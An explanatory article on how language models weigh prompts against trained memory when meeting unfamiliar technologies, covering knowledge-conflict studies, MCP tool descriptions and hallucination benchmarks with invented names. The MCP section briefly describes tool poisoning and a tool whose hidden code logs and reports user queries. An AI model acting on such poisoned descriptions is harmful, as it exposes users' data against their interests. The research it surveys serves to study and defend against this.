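# How Language Models Trust Descriptions of Unfamiliar Technologies

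## What a model has to go on when it meets something new

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which sets billions of numbers, called weights, that normally stay fixed afterward. People then use the model for months or years, while others release devices, software and technical standards that appear nowhere in its training data. When a user asks about one of these, or connects the model to one, the model often has only a description to go on, such as a product page, a manual, or a line or two from the maker. The description may be accurate, outdated, careless or deliberately false. Whether models can tell the difference matters more now that many of them act on what they read instead of only answering questions.

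### Memory, context and the cutoff

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and holds in its weights (or parameters). It is usually called memory for short, but it is not a set of stored pages, and a model cannot check it to find out where a fact came from.

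Context is everything the model can read when it answers: the instructions from the company that runs the application (the system prompt), the user's message, the conversation so far, documents, descriptions of tools and the results that tools return. Reading the context does not change the model's weights. If a user explains a new gadget on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the model will not have the explanation unless the application supplies it again.

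The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. It precedes the model's release, and the gap between the cutoff and the present grows while the model stays in service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a launch date of September 8, 2026 and an earliest possible withdrawal date of September 8, 2027, when the cutoff will be more than sixteen months old. Cheaper models can have older cutoffs. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a June 2026 cutoff, its *Claude Fable 5.1* page still listed a February 2025 cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's fastest model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in the November lineup, including the cheapest.

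The boundary is also less sharp than a single date suggests. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a training set holds relatively little about the last months it covers. Anthropic therefore publishes one date for reliable knowledge and another for training data. For Haiku 4.5 these are February and July 2025, and *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how recent a model's financial knowledge is, put the practical boundary in February. Other models match their official dates less closely. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the dependable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. It declined to answer 5.9% of questions about events before the measured boundary and 32.2% of questions about later events, so it still attempted most of the later ones.

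*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the only strict upper limit on what a model can have learned, and notes that even this limit fails if a developer adds later facts to the system prompt. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes such an addition from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which has a May 2026 cutoff. According to the passage, Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The passage adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and instructs the model to confirm the events if a user asks, and not to deny them.

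*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), lists the drawbacks of other ways to keep a model current. Editing facts in the weights can make the model's knowledge inconsistent. Continued training is expensive and can make a model forget older material. Retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents and places them in the context, avoids these problems, but it leaves the old version of a fact in the weights while the new one is in the context.

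### When sources disagree

Xu and colleagues sort such disagreements into three kinds, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same three. Their running example is the question of which national team has won the most football World Cups. Suppose a model has learned that Brazil leads with five titles.

- If the user writes that it must be Argentina, the prompt contradicts the weights. This is a context-memory conflict.
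- If one passage in the prompt credits Germany and another credits Brazil, the conflict is inter-context: two pieces of context disagree, whatever the model remembers.
- If the model answers Brazil to one wording of the question and Italy to another, with nothing in the prompt to account for the change, the conflict is intra-memory. Xu and colleagues trace it largely to inconsistencies in the training data.

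Most of the research, and most of the trouble with new technologies, concerns context-memory conflict, but conflicts within memory and within the context matter too. A product released just before the cutoff may have left only rumors and early reviews in the training data, which are likely to make the model's memory of it inconsistent. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of intra-memory conflict, notes that additional context gives some control over a clash between prompt and memory, whereas contradictions inside memory come from the training data itself. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on clashes within the context, using 5,781 examples, and found that they resolved the clashes poorly and consistently favored whichever evidence came earlier. The tasks were reasoning and summarization, without tools. If the same preference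 carries over to tool use, though, a tool's description would have an advantage over a later result that contradicts it, because the model reads the description first.

Context can conflict with a model's memory for two reasons. Xu and colleagues call the first temporal misalignment, where the world has changed since training, so the context is right and the memory is out of date. The second is misinformation, where someone has put a false claim in the context and the memory is right. Both give the model the same kind of input, text that disagrees with what it learned.

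Conflicts between a text and what a model learned in training may be less common in use than in experiments. Researchers usually create these conflicts, for instance by swapping one name for another in a passage. Augenstein reports that they were rare in the documents her group collected, which were ones people would really retrieve to check a claim. Much of the text a model is given about a new thing will have no counterpart in what it learned in training.

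### Contradicted, unknown, or built from familiar parts

A description of something new can contradict what the model has learned, cover something it has learned nothing about, or explain something unfamiliar in terms of familiar parts. The model has different ways to judge the description in each case, and a single technical document can contain all three.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which outside programs offer tools to AI applications. In July 2026 its maintainers published a new version that, among other changes, removes the exchange of messages that used to open a connection (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A model that learned MCP from older documentation has learned that this exchange is required, so the new specification contradicts what it learned. In this case the specification is right. But a forger could write a page in the same style that removes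 a step the protocol still needs, and that page would contradict what the model learned in the same way. A contradiction therefore gives the model a reason to look harder, but doesn't show which source is right.

The events in the export-control notice in Claude's system prompt happened after its training cutoff, so nothing in its weights confirms or contradicts them. A model is in the same position with a company's internal software that never appeared on the public web. In both cases, it can judge a description only by its consistency and its source. A model's failure to recognize a product is fair evidence that the product doesn't exist if it is supposed to be well known and date from 2015, but not if it is from last month. To tell these cases apart, a model needs an accurate idea of its own cutoff. A model that placed its cutoff two years too early, as GPT-OSS-120B did, would assume some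 things were too recent for it to know when it should have heard of them.

Most new technology rearranges old technology, which gives a model much more to work with. The July release also changed how a tool gets input from the user, such as a confirmation, partway through a job. Earlier, the server had to hold a connection open during the exchange. Now it sends back a reply marked as needing input, and the application repeats the original request with the answer attached. A model that has never seen this arrangement has still learned about web requests, replies and retries. It can work out the consequences, and it could spot a description that made no technical sense.

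A model cannot tell from the familiar parts of a description whether the description is true of the actual thing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the example of a tool described as a weather lookup. Its code does look up the weather, but it also saves the city in a usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The description mentions none of this, and because weather lookups are ordinary, general knowledge gives a model no reason to doubt it.

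### How a tool description reaches a model

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as the weather tool, over several steps instead of only replying in text. The tools are ordinary programs that search files, query databases or send messages. MCP is now a very common way to connect them. Its maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in July 2026.

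The architecture overview from Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's remote computers. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that manages the connection to that server.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry in the list contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies the inputs the tool takes and their types. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, gives the example of a tool named get_weather. Its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its schema requires one input, a city name or zip code. The application merges the entries from all its servers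 into one registry that the model can read. If the user asks whether it is warm in New York, the model compares the request with the descriptions, selects get_weather and fills in New York as the location. The application intercepts this call and passes it to the right server, which runs its code and returns a line of text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy conditions. That text is added to the context, and the model writes its answer.

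A tool's code never enters the model's context, which Shi and colleagues call the visibility gap. They use "tool description" for the name, schema and explanatory text together, since these are all the model sees when it chooses a tool. The name and schema show how to call the tool. The explanatory text has to convey everything else, including when to use the tool and what side effects it has. An agent that can open files could in principle read the source of a server on the same machine, but the protocol doesn't include this step or any other built-in way to verify that a description is accurate. It does let applications check the form of a result, but such a check can confirm only that a temperature is a number, not that it is for the right city.

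Shi and colleagues use the term "description-code inconsistency" for cases where a tool's description and its code disagree. The tool may do something other than what the description promises, or it may have effects that the description leaves out. This is often unintentional, as when a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the description. In tool poisoning, someone deliberately writes the description to steer the model against the user's interests, and the description may still match the code.

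The specification says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications must distrust a tool's annotations (optional notes on how it behaves) unless they come from a trusted server. But it leaves the choice of tool to the model, and a server can change its list of tools at any time. An application that has subscribed to such changes then fetches the new list and updates what the model sees, even in the middle of a conversation. A server's name doesn't establish where a text came from or who vouches for it, because servers choose their own names and two of them may choose the same one.

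### Two errors, and no rule that avoids both

A model can accept a false description, which might lead an agent to give a user's data to a tool that secretly shares it. It can also reject a true description, and might then deny that a real product exists or leave a working tool unused. Models make both errors, at rates that vary widely with the model and the question.

The simplest policies are to always believe the prompt or never believe it. Let *p* be the share of descriptions that are false, *A* the average harm from accepting a false one, and *R* the average harm from rejecting a true one. The average harm per description is then *pA* under blanket trust and (1 − *p*)*R* under blanket distrust. Suppose one description in ten is false, which is about the share of MCP tools in which Shi and colleagues found an inconsistency. Blanket distrust is then wrong nine times as often as blanket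 trust, but it still does less harm overall if accepting a false description is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That is easy to imagine for a tool that moves money, but not for one that reports the weather.

A model would still make mistakes if it followed the more sensible-looking rule of believing a description unless it contradicts memory. It would reject the July 2026 change to MCP, which was real, and accept the weather tool, which kept records without disclosing it. The rule also doesn't help a model that remembers nothing about a technology, because neither a true nor a false description would contradict its memory.

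Xu and colleagues similarly criticize the remedies proposed by 2024. Some researchers had trained or prompted models to stick to the context, and others to resist it. Xu and colleagues judge these remedies ineffective because they do not separate outdated memory from false context. A year later, Augenstein still considered the question of when context should override memory underexplored. To tell outdated memory from false context, a model needs evidence beyond the disputed statement, such as the statement's origin, a second source or a trial of the technology itself. The notice in Claude's system prompt partly meets this need. It comes from the model's developer, links to the company's public statement, and instructs the model to look for newer information whenever it can search.

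## How a model weighs the prompt against its memory

Whether a model trusts a description too much or too little depends on how much trust the description deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives a yardstick. A careful reader starts from the odds that a claim was true before the description turned up. The reader then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a source of this kind makes the claim when it is true than when it is false:

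odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose a manufacturer claims on its web page that its phone battery charges fully in five minutes, and that manufacturers are four times as likely to make such a claim when it is true as when it is false. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. A battery engineer who gave it a 1% chance starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 4 to 99, or about 4%. The two readers trust the page equally and reason equally well, so their conclusions differ only because their initial beliefs did.

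Further sources add evidence only to the extent that they are independent, so four copies of one press release count as one page. Each new independent page of the same quality would multiply the engineer's odds by four again, and it would take four pages in total to make the promise more likely true than false (256 to 99).

A model does not store its prior or the likelihood ratio as explicit numbers. The closest equivalent to its prior is the probability it gives each answer without the description, which may be little better than a guess for a product newer than the training cutoff. The likelihood ratio should depend on who wrote the description and what the writer stood to gain. Researchers can infer how much the model trusts a description by comparing its answers with and without it.

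### Scoring the change in an answer

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores to measure how a model weighs the prompt against its memory. In the paper's opening example, a model reads that Harry hugged Voldemort and must then say how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The training data contains plenty about their enmity, which should reduce the hug's influence on the answer. If the sentence is about Susie and Alia instead, the model has almost no other information about them.

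The persuasion score belongs to a single context, such as the sentence about the hug. It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, between the model's answers with the context and its answers without it:

persuasion score = sum over all answers *a* of *p*(*a* with context) × ln [*p*(*a* with context) ÷ *p*(*a* without context)]

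The unit is the nat, a unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. (In the formal definition, "without context" means the model's answers averaged over all the contexts it might have seen, not its answers to the bare question.)

For example, a model might answer a yes-or-no question with probability 0.9 for "no" and 0.1 for "yes", then shift to 0.8 and 0.2 after reading a description that favors "yes". The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.04 nats. The table adds two larger shifts and gives the likelihood ratio that would justify each shift for a careful reader.

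| Before (no / yes) | After (no / yes) | Persuasion score | Likelihood ratio that would justify the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.04 nats | 2.25 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.36 nats | 36 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.60 nats | 49 |

The undecided model ends up 98% sure of "yes", but its score is less than half that of the model that went from 10% to 80%. The score measures how far a model moves rather than how sure it ends up, and an undecided model has less far to move. With two answers and an even start, no context can score above 0.69 nats. Yet the undecided model shows the greatest trust in its source, since only a likelihood ratio of 49 would justify its change. A modest persuasion score for a description of an unfamiliar product therefore doesn't show that the model was cautious. The score also doesn't depend on direction, so a description that moved the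 undecided model to 98% "no" would get the same 0.60.

A model's susceptibility score for a question about a particular thing is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by how likely each context is. Suppose half of all descriptions of a new sensor say it is waterproof and half say it is not. A model that moves from an even split to 98% certainty in whichever answer the description gives has a susceptibility of 0.60 nats on that question. If the sensor is old and famous, and the descriptions only move the model from 90% to 85% or 95%, the score is about 0.01 nats. The score cannot exceed the uncertainty in the model's answers, and it equals that uncertainty only when the context completely determines the answer.

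### Real names and invented ones

To test whether context sways a model less when it concerns a familiar name, Du and colleagues took 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, from a public database. For each kind, they collected 50 real names and 50 invented by GPT-4, and wrote 600 short contexts. They tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Pythia's training text is public, so they could discard any invented name that appeared in it.

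In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the invented names had significantly higher susceptibility than the real ones on 73 of the 122 kinds of fact for open questions, and on 61 for yes-no questions. The gap generally widened with model size. It was missing in the smallest model, which may have stored too little about the real names.

A careful reader would show the same pattern. With a likelihood ratio of four, the battery page's persuasion score is about 0.19 nats for the undecided reader and 0.02 for the engineer. High susceptibility to text about an unknown thing is a fault only if the text doesn't deserve trust. This experiment can't determine whether it does, because its contexts were bare sentences with no author or publisher.

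Unfamiliarity did not always make a difference. Du and colleagues suspect that on the questions where it didn't, the model knew little about the real names either. They also counted how often each name appeared near its correct answer in the training text, and found that susceptibility fell as the count rose, though the correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). The upper limit of the scores fell more clearly than the average, because names that often appeared near their answers rarely had high scores, while the scores of rare ones could be high or low.

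Relevance had the most consistent effect. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts about something else on 95% to 100% of the open questions and 83% to 100% of the yes-no questions, depending on the model.

Assertiveness had a narrower effect. Putting "Definitely" in front of a claim made it more persuasive on most yes-no questions but on few open ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the word "definitely" may simply make the word "yes" more likely. A careful reader would give the word little weight, since it is as easy to add to a false claim as to a true one. Persuasion scores are also harder to interpret on yes-no questions. Contexts that changed the model's answer had significantly higher scores than those that didn't on 59% of open questions, but on only 34% of yes-no questions.

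The scores also use only the probability of the next word, because sampling full answers would have taken too much compute. Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, so the direction of these effects probably carries over to current assistants better than their magnitude does.

### Stubborn models and gullible ones

Two widely cited experiments seem to contradict each other about what models do when a text disagrees with their memory. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found models that ignored the text, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found models that followed it almost every time.

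Longpre and colleagues created conflicts between a text and the model's memory by swapping names in the text. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US had fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. Their memorization ratio is the share of answers that match the model's memory, out of all answers that match either its memory or the altered text.

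The models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, further trained on a set of questions and passages. For the main version, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in it. So the model favored its memory over the passage mostly when the answer had appeared in that training. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% in the smallest version to at least 50% in the largest.

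The same experiments suggest that developers can raise or lower a model's trust in context through its training data. T5 models relied more on memory after training on poorly matched passages than after training on passages that always contained the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data and rewarded the altered answer, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. But this training raised the model's trust in false passages as much as in true ones, which Xu and colleagues objected to in their survey.

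Xie and colleagues repeated the name swaps on eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and again found that the models tended to favor their memory over the passage. They also noticed that swapping a name leaves signs that the passage was changed. One passage called London the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write passages from scratch in support of a wrong answer. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited a government website, a royal palace and the city's museums as evidence.

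Fluent passages changed the result. When the prompt contained two that contradicted the remembered answer and none that supported it, the models kept that answer in only 1.7% to 15.8% of cases on questions about people, places and creative works, and in 2.6% to 44.9% on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The Bayesian engineer would need an extraordinary source before accepting a different capital for France. However, the instructions told the models to answer from the evidence, so these figures reflect compliance with instructions as well as trust in the passages.

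When Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their remembered answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT gave the remembered answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%. With two contradicting passages and no supporting one, the rates were 3.7% and 8.9%. They call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits existing beliefs. But the preference may be reasonable, because two equally credible passages that contradict each other cancel out and leave a reader's earlier belief unchanged. By that standard, a model with a firm memory should nearly always keep its answer, and ChatGPT's 43% is low.

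ChatGPT's sensitivity to length is harder to justify. When Xie and colleagues gave it one passage that supported its memory and one that contradicted it, ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. That fell to 18.8% when they cut the contradicting passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. Detail can be a sign of real knowledge, but ChatGPT had invented all the detail in the contradicting passages. A model could therefore be less likely to accept a short, accurate correction to something it remembers than a long, false one.

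The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Google's PaLM 2 kept its remembered answer 38.6% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 72.2% when it came last, so it favored the later passage. ChatGPT tended to favor the earlier passage, and order had little effect on GPT-4. So any advantage a tool description gains from coming before the tool's results probably depends on the model.

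### The same conflict under different instructions

In most of these experiments, a model was supposed to answer from the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task while keeping the conflicts the same. They first established which answer a model gave consistently from memory, then showed it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

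GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, was the strongest model tested. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it gave its remembered answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer. This fell to 33.7% when the passage contradicted the answer plausibly, but only to 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy out a sentence.

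With Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B, the same change to a passage can improve results on one task and worsen them on the other. The figures are percentages of answers that gave what the task asked for.

| Passage | Task: answer from the passage | Task: answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's memory | 87.4 | 76.7 |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 70.2 | 25.7 |
| Contradicts it plausibly and explains why | 85.5 | 4.1 |
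| Contradicts it absurdly | 41.6 | 48.4 |

Adding an explanation restored the model's score to nearly perfect when it was supposed to follow the passage, but the model almost never gave its remembered answers when it was supposed to rely on memory. Summarizing a new product's manual requires a model to follow the text, while judging whether the manual can be right requires it to use what it remembers. A single figure for how much a model "trusts context" cannot describe how well it does both.

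Sun and colleagues drew their questions from collections in which real sources disagree and more than one answer is acceptable, so the 33.7% does not measure how often GPT-5.2 resisted falsehoods. A plausible contradiction was often a defensible answer, and the model's memory may not have been very firm. The model did, however, fail to set the passage aside when told to. In the smaller model Mistral-7B, a stricter instruction to use its own knowledge raised accuracy against plausible contradictions only from 15.3% to 23.1%.

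Repetition also worked, although it adds no evidence. Repeating a passage helped models on passage-only tasks about as much as a written explanation did, or more, and it did less harm on memory tasks. *Memory vs. Context?* found an even larger effect in Pythia models. When a prompt stated a false capital twice in a row instead of once, models of every size chose the false capital 85% to 97% of the time.

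A model's memory can also cause it to make mistakes when grading another model's work. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether answers matched a given reference, regardless of the facts. It sometimes marked a matching answer wrong because the answer was factually false. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Developers who use one model to check whether another has followed a new document could run into the same problem.

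### Do three regimes settle the disagreement?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these studies only seem to disagree because they examined different situations. The paper sorts them into three regimes and names the main influence in each:

- If a model sees one document and nothing brings its own answer into play, the quality of the document decides, above all its coherence.
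- If the document competes openly with the model's own answer, for example because the model has just given it, the strength of the memory decides.
- If the instructions name the source to use, the task decides.

The paper frames the problem as a conflict between two figures, 47% of answers from memory in Longpre's experiments and 96% from context in Xie's. Neither is a good summary. The 47% is hard to reconcile with the ratios of 1.5% to 29.5% that Longpre and colleagues give for their main model. The 96% is about right for ChatGPT, but the figure ranged from 55% to 98% across the eight models and two sets of questions. The contrast between models that keep to memory and models that follow the context is still real, and coherence is a good explanation for it because Xie and colleagues got both results from the same models.

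Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, each with a false sentence such as a wrong name for a film's director. With no earlier answer in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had first answered the question from memory, whether correctly or incorrectly. The drop was larger for famous subjects, where GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 71.0% of the time, compared with 94.6% for obscure ones. Telling GPT-5.5 that it had given a certain answer before, without including that earlier exchange in the conversation, had almost no effect.

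In a smaller test with 100 questions, the instructions specified which source the models should use. All five models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%. The open models followed it more often, with Llama 4 Maverick at 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 at 70.8%.

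This agrees with Sun and colleagues that the task can reverse which source a model follows. Their numbers fit less well with the rest of the account, which implies that a passage's content should matter little once the instructions name a source. Under the same instruction to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 kept its answer 71.8% of the time against absurd passages and 33.7% against plausible ones. On the passage-only task, too, Jeripity Venkata found near-perfect compliance, whereas GPT-5.2 had lost about 31 points.

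Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, and the instruction to use its own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors. The false sentences were short and sometimes ridiculous, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Sun's passages were longer and often came from real sources. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. Fame still mattered when the instructions named the source. Llama followed the false sentence 55.9% of the time for obscure subjects and 27.3% for famous ones. Jeripity Venkata accepts that the influences combine in this way. The regimes are therefore more useful as a list of conditions to check before comparing two studies than as three separate mechanisms.

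The evidence looks most mixed when the prompt contains a single document. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence, and relies on earlier studies for that part of the argument. *Memory vs. Context?* tested it in 31 open models by replacing a one-line false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Every model became more likely to follow the context, by 19 percentage points in the median model, which so far supports the framework. But the wording of the question, with the false claim unchanged, mattered more than any document. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of".

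Even irrelevant text could change how often models answered from the prompt rather than from memory. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of answers from the prompt in one Pythia model from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen and Ministral models, it lowered the share by as much as 39 percentage points. These tests used raw text without the chat format that assistants normally receive, so the changes may be smaller in everyday use. Still, one prompt is not enough to judge whether a model generally favors the prompt or its memory.

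Larger models in the study tended to keep their remembered answers more often, but only 17 of the 31 models clearly did so more for countries that people write about more often. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect, possibly because their training data was so large that they had firmly stored facts about even obscure countries. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On average, it moved Qwen3 models 12.7 points away from memory and the Instruct versions of Ministral 20.9 points toward it.

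Adjusting a model's internal activations can also change how much it relies on the prompt relative to its memory. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this by adjusting them along a single direction. However, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that such results leave open whether an unaltered model makes its choice that way.

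### Real documents and facts that change

Experimenters wrote or altered most of the passages in these studies, and Augenstein's group found, by comparing such tests with real documents, that they exaggerate how often models reject a text. No feature was enough on its own to predict when a model would fail to use a document, but some helped. Models made more use of text from fact-checking sites, possibly because it is direct and assertive, and of documents that appeared after the claim in question. They made less faithful use of long documents, so the advantage ChatGPT gave longer passages may not extend to full-length manuals. References to outside sources, which a careful reader would value because they allow checking, had little to do with whether a model used the text.

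Using a variant of the persuasion score, Augenstein's group found that altered contexts moved models more on stable facts than on changing or disputed ones. A fact's tendency to change predicted resistance to the altered context better than its popularity did. A careful reader would do the opposite, holding on to a fact that never changes, such as a date of birth, and giving way easily on one that changes often, such as the current version of a program. If the finding holds for products and software, models will be slowest to accept updates on the facts that most often need them. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of times volunteers had edited a subject's entry in the public database Wikidata, and found none. But most of those questions asked who had directed or written something, and those answers do not change, however often people edit the entry.

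## Claims about things the model has never met

A model has no knowledge against which to check a prompt about a device that came out last month or one that somebody made up. In Du and colleagues' tests on Pythia, the prompt's text often influenced models more when they lacked knowledge of the subject. Researchers study this problem using things that don't exist. A model can't have learned any facts about them, so any details it gives are either its own invention or copied from someone else's.

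### Building 62,411 things that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 names from parts of real ones in medicine, science, law, public events, places and creative works. To make a new term, their software spliced words together and put the result into an existing phrase. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other named things, it joined a common frame such as "Battle for" to a distinctive word from another name, such as "Wagner". Many of the names sound real, such as the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival.

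Some combinations were bound to exist already, so Jung and Gonen searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared in it. They then removed some of the names that shared a frame. The remaining names could still refer to real things, because Dolma stops in 2023 and an exact search misses variant spellings. In a sample of 2,260 names, a live web search flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group did not change the findings.

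Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer abstained. Abstaining included admitting ignorance, asking for more context, suggesting that the user meant something else, and openly guessing from the parts of the name. Any answer that described the thing as if it existed, without enough caution, counted as a hallucination. On 120 sample answers, the judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

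### Whether it exists and what it means

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. Those six, all widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, hallucinated on average 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when asked what it means. Google's Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, with rates of 46.5% and 86.7%. The other five average about 10% and 23%.

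Both kinds of question used the same names, so the averages imply that in at least one case in six, a model described something that it had not said was real when asked directly. The model often gives a sound answer about whether something exists when asked, but doesn't address the matter otherwise, so ignorance alone doesn't explain this result.

Newer and larger models were no safer. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

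| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |

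Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, affirmed the existence of about one in sixteen invented terms but defined two in five. Across the three Flash versions, results on the meanings of terms got worse with each release, while the rates for named events and works fell and then rose (31.7%, 18.9% and 30.8%). Within the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama defined nearly twice as many invented terms as the 8-billion one, but it is also a later release, so size may not be the only cause.

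Models that write out their reasoning before answering also did badly. With little reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B affirmed only 4.1% of the invented terms but defined 54.8%. More reasoning lowered both rates, but the comparison is unreliable because many of the longer attempts hit the length limit before answering. Specialist training had mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for its general counterpart. The legal model SaulLM hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the model it was built on.

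A model that claimed never to have heard of anything would score perfectly on invented names but be useless. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about common real things. The three best of the six models on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real ones, so part of their success may come from a general reluctance to answer.

Answers that abstain can also contain invented details. When Jung and Gonen asked about a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B's answer described it as not a widely known incident, then gave a date and an airport for a supposed collision involving a Delta shuttle train. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining answers by hand and found false information in 11.

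### What the question takes for granted

The question "When was the festival founded?" presupposes that the festival exists, so a model can deny this only by challenging the question instead of answering it directly. Language models tend to accept the premise because they produce likely continuations of text, and in ordinary writing a date nearly always follows such a question. People rarely ask when something began if it never did. The model therefore assumes the thing exists and fills in the details from what it has learned about similar names. Consistent with this, invented names that looked more plausible drew more hallucinations, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Jung and Gonen also cite research that attributes this tendency to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain.

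Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Asking when something was discovered presupposes as much as asking what it means, yet the six models hallucinated less on dates (22% on average) and places (29%) than on meanings. They also hallucinated less on dates and places than on a term's uses, its origins as a word and its relation to other terms. Llama 3.1 8B gave dates for only 1.4% of the invented names, though it affirmed 10.0% as real. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place has to be specific, whereas many different definitions could sound right. If that is the reason, new products are a problem, because people mostly want to know what a product does and what it is good for, and many different answers to those questions could also sound right.

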